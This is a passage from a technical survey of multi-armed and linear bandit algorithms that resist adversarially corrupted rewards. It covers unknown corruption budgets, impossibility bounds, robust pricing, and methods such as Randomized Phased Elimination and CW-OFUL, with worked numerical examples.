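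Zuo proposes giving up on sublinear regret and measuring the learner's total reward as a fraction of the best arm's total reward. Two of Zuo's algorithms bring this fraction as close to 1 as desired if C grows more slowly than T. Both are based on ideas from smoothed analysis, which adds small random perturbations to a problem, and from economic models of people who usually pick the best option.

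ε-greedy with a fixed exploration rate shows why such a guarantee is possible. Its q doesn't shrink as T grows, so the damage of about C/q grows no faster than the budget, and exploration costs a small constant share of the reward. In the two-ad example, a fraction of 0.99 would allow the learner to lose 6,000 of the 600,000 clicks that ad A would bring in a million rounds, and ten times as many in ten million.

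## Can the learner do without knowing the budget?

SE-WR, which is elimination with wider intervals, needs an upper bound on the budget before play begins, and it can perform badly if that bound is too high or too low. In the two-ad example, suppose there are a million rounds, δ = 1%, and average clean rewards equal the true means. If the learner assumes a budget of 10,000 and nobody attacks, it shows each ad about 244,000 times before it drops ad B, and loses 24,400 clicks. If it assumes 266, it loses only about 1,690 clicks when nobody attacks, but an adversary that erases about 1,100 clicks can make it drop ad A and lose almost 100,000.

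A platform that suffers click fraud rarely knows how many false clicks to expect. Not knowing this budget worsens the learner's regret guarantee by little more than logarithmic factors if the adversary is weak. But a learner that faces a strong adversary without knowing the budget cannot guarantee regret that grows only linearly with it.

### Running several guesses at once

Multi-layer elimination, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF resist weak adversaries without using the budget. Wei and colleagues give a more general method, which turns an algorithm that needs an upper bound on C∞ into one that doesn't. Whenever the bound is correct, the original algorithm must have regret of order √T plus the bound, up to factors that may depend on the problem.

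The learner runs several copies of this algorithm, each with its own guess at the budget. In every round it draws one copy at random, plays the arm which that copy chooses, and shows the reward to that copy only. The lowest guess is about √T, and each further guess is twice the previous one. For a million rounds, the copies look roughly like this:

| Guess | Probability of drawing the copy | Corruption the copy receives if the guess is exactly right |
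|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 512 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 512 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,048,576 | 1/2,048 | 512 |

As in multi-layer elimination, a copy that runs in an eighth of the rounds receives about an eighth of a weak adversary's corruption. The copy with a guess of 4,096 therefore only has to allow for corruption of about 512, plus a margin for bad luck. Every other copy has to allow for the same amount, so high guesses hurt the learner no more than low ones.

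The learner compares the copies' rewards to find out whether the lowest guess is too low. It divides each copy's total observed reward by the probability of drawing that copy, which estimates what the copy would have earned by playing in every round. If all the guesses are high enough, each estimate should differ from the best arm's total by no more than the copy's permitted regret plus random error. If one copy's estimate falls below that of a copy with a higher guess by more than permitted regret and random error can account for, the lowest guess is almost certainly too low. The learner then discards the copy with the lowest guess and restarts the others with new probabilities.

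Suppose the true budget is 3,000. The copy with a guess of 1,024 receives about 1,500 of the corruption, which is more than it allows for, while the copy with a guess of 4,096 receives only about 375. If the corruption makes the first copy drop the best arm, its reward falls behind and the learner detects this. Otherwise, the learner may never discard the first copy, but keeping it loses little reward.

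The learner loses some reward before it notices the shortfall, because a rarely drawn copy gives a noisy comparison. If the lowest guess is G, the learner draws the first adequate copy in only about G/C∞ of the rounds, so the shortfall that can go unnoticed is of order √(T × C∞/G), plus a term of order C∞. With G = √T, the square root is the geometric mean of √T and C∞, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. According to Liu and colleagues, the method multiplies a regret bound of the form √T + C∞ by only about log T.

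A learner whose guesses start at √T may lose about √T even on an easy problem. Wei and colleagues therefore add a second version, whose regret is of order 1/Δ + C∞ when this is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best. This version starts from low guesses. Once the lowest guess is high enough, the copy of the algorithm that uses it plays the best arm in more than half of its rounds, so the learner can identify that arm. The learner then plays the arm in most rounds and lets a robust algorithm choose among the other arms in the rest. If the arm's lead turns out to be too small, the learner doubles its guess and starts again. Like the theorem for Tsallis-INF, this version needs a single best arm.

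### Two worlds the learner can't tell apart

A strong adversary can often defeat this method in the same way as multi-layer elimination, and a cleverer method would not help. Consider two worlds, each with two arms and a million rounds:

- In the first world, arm 1 always pays 0.5, arm 2 always pays 0, and there is no adversary.
- In the second world, arm 1 always pays 0.5 and arm 2 always pays 1, but a strong adversary changes arm 2's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it.

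Suppose the learner's regret without corruption is at most R = 1,000. Each pull of arm 2 adds 0.5 to its regret in the first world, so it pulls that arm at most 2,000 times. In the second world it sees the same rewards, so it makes the same choices, provided we give it the same random numbers in both worlds if it chooses at random. The adversary therefore changes at most 2,000 rewards, by 1 each. The learner loses 0.5 in each of the other rounds, of which there are at least 998,000, so it loses at least 499,000 in total.

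If the bound of 1,000 applies only to the learner's average regret, the learner pulls arm 2 at most 2,000 times on average. It therefore pulls arm 2 at most 4,000 times in at least half of all runs. A budget of 4,000 is enough to hide arm 2 until the end of those runs, and the average loss is still at least 249,000.

Suppose a learner that doesn't know C had regret of at most 1,000 + 10C for every C. Without corruption (C = 0), its regret would be at most 1,000. With a budget of 2,000, its regret should be at most 21,000, but the adversary above makes it lose 499,000. The same contradiction arises for any bound of the form a√T + bC once T is large enough, because an adversary with a budget of 2a√T can force a loss of about T/2.

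A learner that knew C was at most 2,000 could avoid this loss, but, like SE-WR, it would incur extra regret even with no adversary. It would have to see about 4,000 zeros from arm 2 before it could conclude that the arm's mean reward is at most 0.5, and these pulls would add 2,000 to its regret in the first world. A learner that doesn't know the budget has to stop pulling arm 2 sooner, because the budget may be zero.

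A weak adversary needs far more corruption to exploit this. Suppose the learner makes its 2,000 pulls of arm 2 by drawing the arm with probability 0.002 in every round. To hide the arm, a weak adversary has to plan a change of size 1 in each of the million rounds, so C∞ is 1,000,000, which is 500 times the corruption the strong adversary needs.

If the learner follows a fixed rule instead, a weak adversary can again keep C∞ equal to C, and the argument for the strong adversary applies in full. A learner that doesn't know the budget must therefore randomise to get a linear guarantee, even against a weak adversary.

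Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved the impossibility for two arms and a budget of 2R, if R is at most T/16. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, similarly showed that if a learner's regret without corruption is near the optimum, of order √T, budgets above about √T can make its regret linear. They note that a learner with worse regret without corruption, say of order T^0.75, may still have sublinear regret at larger budgets.

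The argument works only if there is an arm that the learner rarely tries. Bogunovic and colleagues also study a contextual problem in which the options vary randomly from round to round, enough that a learner keeps learning about all of them even if it always takes the one that looks best. In that problem, a strong adversary adds regret that is linear in C, even though the learner doesn't know C.

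### What the learner has to give up

Wang and colleagues turn the impossibility into a trade-off. Suppose a learner that doesn't know C has regret of order T^α + C^β for every C. Without corruption, its regret is of order T^α, so a strong adversary with a budget of that order can make its regret linear. At that budget, the bound has to be at least of order T:

T^α + (T^α)^β ≥ order T.

Since α is below 1, the second term has to reach T. This requires αβ ≥ 1, or β ≥ 1/α. A learner with the best possible regret of √T without corruption therefore can't have a corruption term smaller than C². If its regret without corruption is of order T^(2/3), the corruption term can fall to C^(3/2).

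The same reasoning rules out a bound of the form (log T)^a + C^β for any fixed a and β, because a budget of about (log T)^a would be enough to make regret linear. Against a weak adversary, BARBAT achieves such a bound on any problem with fixed gaps. Many algorithms for strong adversaries, including the one Di and Gu published in October 2026, still take the budget as an input.

The simplest way to reach the trade-off, which Liu and colleagues describe, is to run an algorithm for known budgets with the budget set to √T. If C is at most √T, the assumption is correct and the regret is of order √T. If C is larger, the algorithm may fail completely, but regret can't exceed T, which is then less than C². Regret is therefore at most of order √T + C² in both cases. The guarantee is stronger than this formula suggests, because regret stays at order √T for any C up to √T instead of growing with C².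 For larger C, there is no guarantee better than T.

### Lowering the guess as play goes on

Wang and colleagues' own algorithm, PE-WR, changes its guess of the budget over time. It builds on a similar algorithm by Bogunovic and colleagues for linear bandits. PE-WR plays in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase the learner pulls all surviving arms equally often, then applies SE-WR's elimination rule to the rewards from that phase alone. The assumed budget starts at √T/K and later halves from phase to phase. With two ads and a million rounds, the learner assumes a budget of 500 in the 1,024-round phase, 64 in the 8,192-round phase, and 8 in the 65,536-round phase.

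The late guesses may be far too low, and the learner may then drop the best arm, but only if a nearly as good arm survives. If it pulls each arm n times in a phase, a budget of C shifts an average by at most C/n, so the best surviving arm is at most about 2C/n worse than the dropped one. The guess first falls below C when n is at least about T/(4C), so the learner then loses at most about 8C²/T per round, or 8C² over the whole game. Later mistakes are smaller because the phases are longer.

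With the other terms included, Wang and colleagues bound the regret by the order of √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Their proof has a gap when there are many arms. They dismiss budgets above (√T)/K because they take the bound to be at least T there, but KC² reaches T only when C reaches √(T/K). With 100 arms and a million rounds, (√T)/K is 10 and √(T/K) is 100. Starting the guesses at √(T/K) repairs the proof and changes the bound only by logarithmic factors.

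### Letting a second bandit algorithm choose the guess

The third approach treats the choice of a guess as a bandit problem. Wang and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of SE-WR with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and modify each copy so that it stops eliminating arms after T/K pulls of each. A second algorithm draws a copy in each round and learns from the rewards which copies to favour. Unlike the copies of Wei and colleagues, each copy allows for its whole guess rather than a share of it, because a strong adversary might use its entire budget in the rounds when that copy runs.

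The resulting bounds on average regret multiply a power of C by a power of T. They are of order √(KC) × T^(2/3) or KC√T, up to logarithmic factors, depending on the algorithm that picks the copies. Any bound of the form T^α × C^β has to reach T when the budget C is T^α, so β must be at least 1/α − 1. Both bounds meet this limit exactly, the first with α = 2/3 and β = 1/2, and the second with α = 1/2 and β = 1.

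The table compares the bounds for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of arms. A dash means the bound is at least T, so it guarantees nothing. The last two columns are for SE-WR with a fixed guess, again with a limit on how long it keeps eliminating arms.

| C | PE-WR, √T + C² | Choosing among copies, √C × T^(2/3) | Choosing among copies, C√T | Fixed guess of 1,000 | Fixed guess of 10,000 |
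|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 31,600 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | – | 316,000 | – | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| 5,000 | – | 707,000 | – | – | 11,000 |

Wang and colleagues compare only their own algorithms for unknown budgets. PE-WR has the lowest bound until C reaches about T^(4/9), which is 464 when T is one million. Above that, the bound containing √C is lower. They conclude that no definitive rule exists for choosing between the algorithms.

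A fixed guess does at least as well as either, apart from constants and logarithms. A guess of √T is as good as PE-WR for small budgets and better for larger ones. A guess of T^(2/3) gives a smaller regret bound than √C × T^(2/3) at every budget where the latter is nontrivial, except when C is about 1. The impossibility argument explains why. A learner that withstands budgets up to B must have regret of at least order B even without corruption, and SE-WR with a guess of B has regret of order B + √T. All of these methods still require choosing in advance how large a budget to withstand.

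These are worst-case bounds, so lowering the guess can still help on a particular problem. With the two ads, δ = 1% and no adversary, PE-WR drops ad B after about 16,400 showings and loses about 1,640 clicks, while SE-WR with a fixed guess of 1,000 loses about 3,720.

### An unknown budget in pricing

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price to each buyer and learns only whether the buyer bought. An adversary can falsify this report in up to C rounds. If the seller knows C, the adversary may see the price before deciding whether to attack. Otherwise, it must decide before the seller draws the price, though it can still choose the false report afterwards. Any round it decides to attack then counts toward the budget whatever the price turns out to be, which makes the adversary weak.

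Without this restriction, the two-world argument would apply. Suppose each buyer would pay up to 1/2 in one world and up to 1 in the other. In the first world, every price above 1/2 loses a sale, so a seller with low regret rarely posts one. In the second world, an adversary that sees the price can report "no sale" only when the price is above 1/2, so the seller keeps charging half of what it could.

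With the restriction, not knowing the budget C adds very little to the seller's regret. If each buyer's value depends linearly on d observable features, Castiglioni and Stradi's regret bound is of order Cd + d² log T when the budget is known. When it is unknown, the bound grows only by a term of order d log² T, and it holds with high probability.

Their algorithm checks its estimates at random. Once the seller can predict what a buyer will pay, it usually posts a price at or slightly below the prediction, but occasionally posts one slightly above. If earlier false reports have made the prediction too low, the buyer accepts the higher price, which exposes the mistake. If the prediction is right, the higher price loses the sale, so the seller can't check often. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (2026) uses similar random checks in the simpler case where every buyer has the same value.

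Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that a bound that is linear in C and holds with probability 1 − 1/T must include the log² T term, even if all buyers have the same value. They divide the game into about log T stretches, each much longer than all the rounds before it. If the seller makes too few checks, some stretch contains very few. The adversary attacks every round before that stretch and a random selection of rounds within it, making buyers who would pay 1 look like buyers who would pay only 1/2. It succeeds if the selection includes every check in that stretch.

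If the attacks cover a tenth of the stretch, an adversary facing three checks succeeds about once in 1,000 runs. That is far too often if the bound may fail only once in a million, so the seller needs about six checks, and in general on the order of log T. With log T stretches, the seller needs on the order of log² T checks in total, and loses a sale on each one where the prediction is right.

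## How much does the order of moves cost in linear bandits?

In a multi-armed bandit, playing one arm tells the learner nothing about the others, so a site with a million ads has to try each of them. In a linear bandit, the learner can generalise. Each action is a vector a of d numbers, such as the features of an ad, and its mean reward is

a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_dθ_d,

where θ is a vector that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees this mean plus noise. If ads have 100 features, it has to estimate only 100 numbers, however many ads there are. Papers usually assume that action vectors have length at most 1 and that mean rewards lie between −1 and 1.

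The multi-armed bandit is the special case in which the learner has d actions, each a vector with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. We call these the axis actions. Their mean rewards are θ₁, …, θ_d, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others.

Liu and colleagues settle how much the order of moves matters when the action set and θ stay the same throughout and the learner knows the budget. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is of order

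- d√T + √d × C∞ against a weak adversary
- d√T + dC against a strong adversary.

With d = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, d√T is 100,000. A weak adversary with a budget of 10,000 adds about another 100,000 to the regret bound. A strong adversary with the same budget adds about a million, which is as large as the number of rounds, so the guarantee is worthless. The budget doesn't change the order of regret until the corruption term exceeds d√T. This happens when the weak adversary's budget C∞ exceeds √(dT), which is 10,000 here, or when the strong adversary's budget C exceeds √T, which is 1,000.

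### Where the factors d and √d come from

The factor d arises even with only the axis actions. These form a multi-armed bandit with K = d, so the earlier lower bound of order KC becomes dC. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that every algorithm, even one that knows C, incurs regret of this order with probability at least 1/2 on some problem.

With the axis actions, a weak adversary can force regret of only order C∞, as the bounds for multi-armed bandits show. It can force more when there are far more actions than dimensions. Liu and colleagues take their lower bound for this case from a 2020 paper by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz on rewards that are only approximately linear. The bound relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, whose inner products are of order 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

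Suppose the actions are vectors of this kind, and θ is r times one of them. That action has mean reward r, and all the others have mean rewards between about −r/√d and r/√d. The adversary can reduce all the other mean rewards to exactly 0 by planning changes of at most r/√d. The learner then observes only zeros plus noise until it picks the good action, and if there are many more actions than rounds, it probably never does. In each round, the adversary uses r/√d of its budget and the learner loses about r, so the total loss is about √d × C∞. The plan is the same in every round, so even an oblivious adversary can carry it out.

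### Choosing which actions to try

A learner that wants to estimate θ has to decide how often to try each action. Suppose it draws actions from a distribution p. The matrix

G = the sum over actions of p(a) × aaᵀ

records how well the draws cover each direction. After m draws, noise in the rewards causes an error of about √(bᵀG⁻¹b/m) in the estimated reward of an action b. This is large if b points in a direction that the draws seldom cover.

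A G-optimal design is a distribution that makes the largest of these errors as small as possible. Such a design satisfies bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every action b, by a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz. The error is therefore at most about √(d/m), even for actions that the learner never tries. The design also needs at most d(d+1)/2 different actions, however many are available.

For example, if the available actions include the axis actions, the learner can draw each axis action with probability 1/d and ignore the rest. G is then the identity matrix divided by d, so bᵀG⁻¹b is d times the squared length of b, and therefore at most d.

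### Randomized Phased Elimination

Liu and colleagues reach both bounds with a single algorithm, Randomized Phased Elimination. It plays in epochs, and in an epoch of m rounds the learner takes these steps:

1. Compute a G-optimal design over the surviving actions.
2. In every round, draw an action afresh from this design and observe its reward.
3. Multiply each drawn action vector by its observed reward, add up the results, and multiply the sum by G⁻¹/m. This gives an estimate of θ.
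4. Use this estimate to predict the reward of every surviving action. Drop any action whose prediction is more than 8√(d log(nT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m below the highest, where n is the number of actions and δ the permitted probability of failure.
5. Double m and start again with new data.

Only the number Z depends on the type of adversary. The learner sets Z to √d × C∞ for a weak adversary and to dC for a strong one.

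The regret bound follows from the threshold in step 4. An action that survives an epoch of m rounds has a gap of at most the order of √(d log(nT/δ)/m) + Z/m. The next epoch has 2m rounds, so it adds regret of order √(dm log(nT/δ)) + Z. The second term is the same for every epoch, and there are about log T epochs, so the total is of order

√(dT log(nT/δ)) + Z log T.

If there are infinitely many actions, the learner can use a fine grid of at most T^d of them. Then log n is about d log T, so the first term becomes d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

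### Two bounds on the same error

The values of Z depend on how far an adversary can shift the predicted reward of an action b in one epoch. This is easy to calculate for the design on the axis actions. The learner expects to play each axis action m/d times, so it estimates the action's mean by dividing its total observed reward by m/d. If the adversary changes one of that action's observed rewards by c, the estimate shifts by dc/m.

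A strong adversary can wait for the rounds in which a particular axis action comes up and use its whole budget C in them, shifting that action's estimate by dC/m. A weak adversary that plans a change of c to the same action shifts the estimate by only c/m on average, because the action comes up with probability 1/d.

But a weak adversary can plan to change all d axis actions by c in the same round, and C∞ rises no more than if it changed only one, because C∞ counts only the largest change. The effect is greatest on an action whose entries all equal 1/√d. Whichever axis action the learner plays, the prediction for that action shifts by dc/m × 1/√d = √d × c/m. Over the whole epoch, the shift is up to √d × C∞/m.

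With 100 features, 100,000 rounds in the epoch and a budget of 1,000, a strong adversary can shift a prediction by 1. A weak adversary can shift it by about 0.01 for an axis action and 0.1 for the combined action.

The general proof has the same structure. A change of c to the reward of action a shifts the prediction for b by c × h(b, a)/m, where h(b, a) = bᵀG⁻¹a is the influence of a on b. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this influence in two ways. For a single draw,

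|h(b, a)| ≤ √(bᵀG⁻¹b) × √(aᵀG⁻¹a) ≤ √d × √d = d.

For the average over the design, which we write as E,

E|h(b, a)| ≤ √(E[h(b, a)²]) = √(bᵀG⁻¹GG⁻¹b) = √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ √d.

A strong adversary can make its changes in the rounds where the influence is greatest, so only the first limit applies, and the shift is at most dC/m. This bound comes from adding up the adversary's changes, so it also holds if the adversary sees the noise. A weak adversary has to commit before the draw, so the second limit applies, and the average shift is at most √d × C∞/m. The actual shift can be larger by chance, but with high probability the excess is at most on the order of the error from ordinary noise, which the threshold already allows for.

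### Why the learner has to draw afresh

Under the second limit, each action must have its design probability in every round, whatever has happened before. Earlier elimination algorithms for linear bandits specify only how often to play each action in an epoch. If the learner plays the first axis action m/d times, then the second, and so on, a weak adversary always knows which action comes next and can force regret of order dC∞, as it can against any deterministic learner. Shuffling the schedule would hide most of the order, but an adversary that counts the plays can still work out which actions are left near the end of the epoch.

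Liu and colleagues show that a deterministic algorithm can also get a factor of √d. Its regret is of order d√T + √d × S, where S is the square root of T times the sum of the squared changes to the chosen actions' rewards. If the adversary changes every reward by the same amount, S equals C, so the regret is of order d√T + √d × C even against a strong adversary. But S gives more weight to large changes. With 100 features and 100 changes of size 1 in a million rounds, √d × S is 100,000, while dC is 10,000.

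### Robust phased elimination

Bogunovic and colleagues had already studied the strong adversary with a deterministic elimination algorithm, robust phased elimination. It uses a nearly optimal design on at most m₀ actions, where m₀ is of order d, up to a log log factor. The learner plays each of these actions at least about m/m₀ times in an epoch and averages its rewards. It then estimates θ from the averages and drops actions much as in Randomized Phased Elimination. For a known budget, the regret is of order

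√(dT log(n/δ)) + d^(3/2) × C log T,

up to log log factors.

The corruption term is √d times larger than the lower bound, and Bogunovic and colleagues suspected they could improve it. Their proof allows the adversary to use its whole budget on each action, so each average can shift by Cm₀/m, and combining the averages adds another factor of √d. But the adversary has only one budget for all the actions, and if we count it once, the prediction for any action shifts by at most C times the largest influence of a single play, which is 2d/m for this design. With a narrower threshold to match, the algorithm has a corruption term of order dC log T, as Randomized Phased Elimination does.

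Bogunovic and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 actions in 5 dimensions, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. They compared the unknown-budget version of their algorithm, robust phased elimination, with Thompson sampling and LinUCB, which extends UCB to linear bandits. By the end, all the algorithms had similar average regret over 10 runs, but individual runs differed widely. In the two worst runs of LinUCB and Thompson sampling, regret was still growing linearly at the end, while in the two worst runs of robust phased elimination it had levelled off.

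### When nobody is attacking

A guarantee in terms of C is also useful when the rewards are genuine but only roughly linear. Suppose the linear model is accurate for good actions and worse for bad ones, so that its error for each action is at most ρ times the action's gap. We can treat this error as corruption of the chosen action's reward. Each round then adds at most ρ times the gap to C, so C is at most ρ times the regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the strong guarantee becomes

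regret ≤ d√T + dρ × regret.

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the regret is at most 2d√T, as if the model were nearly exact. The weak guarantee doesn't help here, because C∞ counts the error of the worst-modelled action in every round, even if the learner never plays it.

Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a general method that doesn't require ρ as an input. They also give a specialised algorithm for linear bandits that tolerates a ρ of order 1/√d, and prove that regret can't be sublinear if ρ exceeds this by more than a logarithmic factor.

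### When the available actions change

In a linear contextual bandit, the set of action vectors changes from round to round. For example, an ad's features may include how well it matches the current visitor's interests. Elimination no longer works in general, because an action may appear only once, so the learner can't replay it to average out the noise.

The standard algorithm for this problem is OFUL, which many papers call LinUCB. It fits θ to all past rewards by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the estimate small until there is enough data. It also keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ whenever the learner plays an action x. The uncertainty of an action is

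u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

which shrinks as the learner plays similar actions. In each round, the learner picks the action with the highest value of predicted reward + β × u(x). Without corruption, a β of order √d, up to logarithms, is enough to cover the noise.

A false reward can do the most damage when the learner plays an action with high uncertainty, because the estimate then rests on few other observations. Changing the reward by c can increase the error, measured on the same scale as β, by up to |c| × u(x). The simplest defence is to increase β in proportion to C, but the learner then explores too much in every round. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2022) proves a bound of order d(C + 1)√T for this approach when the learner knows C. With a million rounds, each unit of C adds about 1,000d to the bound.

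Ding and colleagues also consider an adversary that falsifies the action vectors instead of the rewards. It must do this before the learner chooses, and its changes to all the available actions count toward its budget, so it resembles a weak adversary in both respects. When the budget is known, the same algorithm has regret of the same order.

### How CW-OFUL limits a late mover

He and colleagues remove the factor √T with an algorithm called CW-OFUL, for confidence-weighted OFUL. Its learner picks actions in the same way as OFUL but gives each observation a weight:

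w = 1 if u(x) ≤ α, and w = α/u(x) otherwise.

The weight applies in both the regression and the update of Σ. The threshold α is of order √d/C, so a larger budget C lowers the threshold and makes the learner down-weight uncertain observations more heavily.

With the weight, changing a reward by c adds at most |c| × w × u(x) to the error, and w × u(x) is never more than α. All the changes together therefore add at most αC, which is of order √d, about the same as the noise. A strong adversary can still wait for a rarely tried action, but the learner gives those observations less weight, in proportion to the extra influence they would have had.

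Suppose d = 100 and C = 100, so α is about 0.1, and Σ starts as the identity matrix. The first time the learner plays an axis action, the uncertainty is 1 and the observation gets a weight of 0.1. Later observations of the same action get more weight, and after about 180 plays they count in full.

The learner pays for this protection by learning more slowly about unfamiliar actions. In each round its regret is at most 2β × u(x), with β of order √d, so the total depends on the sum of the uncertainties. He and colleagues bound this sum separately for two kinds of round:

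- In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most the order of √(dT), as in ordinary OFUL. Multiplying by β gives d√T.
- In rounds with reduced weight, w × u(x) = α, so u(x) = w × u(x)²/α. The sum of w × u(x)² over all rounds is only of order d, up to logarithms, because each play reduces the uncertainty of similar actions. The uncertainties therefore add up to at most the order of d/α, or √d × C. Multiplying by β gives dC.

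The regret is of order d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound for a strong adversary. If every suboptimal action in every round has a gap of at least Δ, the bound becomes d²/Δ + dC. Both bounds hold for any sequence of action sets, even if the sets are infinite.

### The open case for weak adversaries

CW-OFUL is deterministic, so it can't benefit from the order of moves. Its corruption term against a weak adversary is dC∞, and the order stays the same when the learner combines CW-OFUL with Wei and colleagues' method for unknown budgets. The lower bound is √d × C∞. In 2024, Liu and colleagues listed this gap as an open problem for action sets that an adversary chooses in every round. The comparison of bounds in Di and Gu's October 2026 paper includes no later result that closes the gap.

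| Algorithm | Action set | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Phased Elimination | fixed | √d × C∞ | dC |
| Robust phased elimination, as published | fixed and finite | d^(3/2) × C∞ | d^(3/2) × C |
| OFUL with larger β | changing | dC∞√T | dC√T |
| CW-OFUL | changing | dC∞ | dC |
| Lower bound | fixed or changing | √d × C∞ | dC |

The table shows only the corruption terms for known budgets, without logarithms.

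Randomized Phased Elimination doesn't extend easily to changing action sets, because it needs many draws from the same design. An adversary that chooses the sets can also remove the learner's randomness by offering only one action in a round. It then knows what the learner will play, so the round adds the same amount to C∞ as to C. The learner has no regret in that round, but it may need the observation later.

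### When chance chooses the action sets

The problem becomes easier if the action sets vary at random, as in the contextual problem of Bogunovic and colleagues described earlier. Their greedy learner always picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Let λ₀ measure how well the actions it picks cover the least-covered direction. Against a strong adversary, its regret is of order

(√(dT log(dT/δ)) + C log T)/λ₀.

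The corruption term depends on d only through λ₀, which is at most 1/d when actions have length at most 1. The term is therefore at least of order dC log T, consistent with the lower bound.

In one experiment by Bogunovic and colleagues, the learner chose in each round among 30 films drawn at random from 1,682. The greedy algorithm, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with a budget of 150 over 20,000 rounds. They point out that the attacks may not have been the strongest possible.

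Another approach turns random action sets into a fixed one when each round's set is drawn independently from the same distribution. For any guess at θ, the learner can compute the average, over rounds, of the action that looks best under that guess. If that action is (1, 0) in half of the rounds and (0, 1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5). An ordinary linear bandit algorithm treats these averages as its actions. When it picks one, the learner plays the available action that looks best under the corresponding guess. The expected reward then equals that of the average action, and the variation between action sets acts as extra noise.

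This reduction should extend the √d × C∞ bound to independent action sets if the learner knows their distribution and runs Randomized Phased Elimination on the averages. When a weak adversary plans a change for every available action, it also determines a change for every guess, and the largest change to a guess is no greater than the largest change to an action. Drawing the guess at random therefore dilutes the corruption as before.

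*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) extends the reduction to action sets that follow a Markov chain. Each set depends on the one before, as it might when a user's interests drift gradually. Recent rewards would bias the algorithm because they reflect the chain's current phase rather than its long-run average, so the learner withholds each reward from the algorithm for a number of rounds of order log T/(1 − γ), where γ is close to 1 if the influence of past sets fades slowly. With γ = 0.9 and a million rounds, the delay is at least about 140 rounds. If the learner doesn't know the chain's long-run distribution, the regret without corruption is of order d√(T log T/(1 − γ)). Buyukkalayci and colleagues list robustness to corruption among the benefits of such reductions, because they allow the use of methods for fixed action sets.

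### Heavy-tailed noise and preference feedback

False rewards are harder to recognise if genuine ones are sometimes extreme. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* studies a strong adversary when the noise may have infinite variance. It assumes only that the average of |noise|^p has a known or unknown finite bound for some p above 1 and at most 2. If this bound and the budget are known and the budget is at least 1, the regret is of order

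d × T^(1/p) + dC × T^((2−p)/(2p)),

up to logarithms. For p = 2 this is the same as CW-OFUL's bound. For p = 1.5 and a million rounds, the first term rises from 1,000d to 10,000d, and each unit of corruption costs ten times as much.

The algorithm discounts observations with high uncertainty, much as CW-OFUL does. It also limits the influence of surprising rewards by using the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small prediction errors but only linearly for large ones. When p is below 2, the cut-off between small and large errors has to rise over time so that the learner doesn't discount too many genuine rewards. The cut-off rises at the rate T^((2−p)/(2p)), which is also the extra factor in the corruption term. Computation per round stays constant, whereas an earlier method for p = 2 solved an optimisation problem that grew with each round.

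In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a user two options and observes only which one the user prefers, so a strong adversary can flip the reported preference after seeing the pair. Di and Gu note that a 2025 paper by Di and colleagues extends CW-OFUL's uncertainty weighting to this kind of feedback.

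## What if the true rewards change from round to round as well?

Most of the algorithms described so far assume that each arm's mean reward stays the same, so the learner can average rewards from different rounds. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that sends data along one of several routes. Delays vary with traffic and may follow no fixed distribution, and an attacker that detects which route the data takes can flood that route with dummy packets.

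In the general model, an opponent chooses the clean reward of every arm at the start of each round, with no limit on how much it changes between rounds. An adversary with a limited budget then falsifies what the learner sees. Regret compares the learner's total clean reward with that of the best single arm over the whole game. Because there are no fixed gaps Δ between arms, bounds of order log T/Δ cannot be achieved. The target is instead regret of order √(KT), which EXP3 attains up to a logarithmic factor when there is no corruption.

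### Absorbing a weak adversary's changes

With K arms and a weak adversary, the learner can use an existing algorithm for changing rewards. Let x_t(a) be the clean reward of arm a in round t, and y_t(a) = x_t(a) + ε_t(a) the reward after the adversary's planned change. Both are set before the learner draws an arm, so the corrupted rewards are another sequence of changing rewards. The learner can run EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3 that adds a small bonus to the estimates of rarely drawn arms. With high probability, its regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, even if the rewards depend on the learner's past draws.

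To return to clean rewards, compare the learner with any arm i. Summing over all rounds,

Σ x_t(i) − Σ x_t(a_t) = [Σ y_t(i) − Σ y_t(a_t)] − Σ ε_t(i) + Σ ε_t(a_t).

EXP3.P keeps the bracketed expression to at most order √(KT), and each of the last two sums is at most C∞ in absolute value. The clean regret is therefore at most order √(KT) + C∞, even if the learner doesn't know the budget. Liu and colleagues mention this bound only in a remark because it follows easily.

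Against a strong adversary, the step from corrupted rewards back to clean rewards fails, as it did with fixed means. The sum Σ ε_t(i) includes the changes planned for rounds in which the learner played some other arm. These changes don't count toward C, so the sum can be of order T even if C is small.

### Changes that no reward vector can explain

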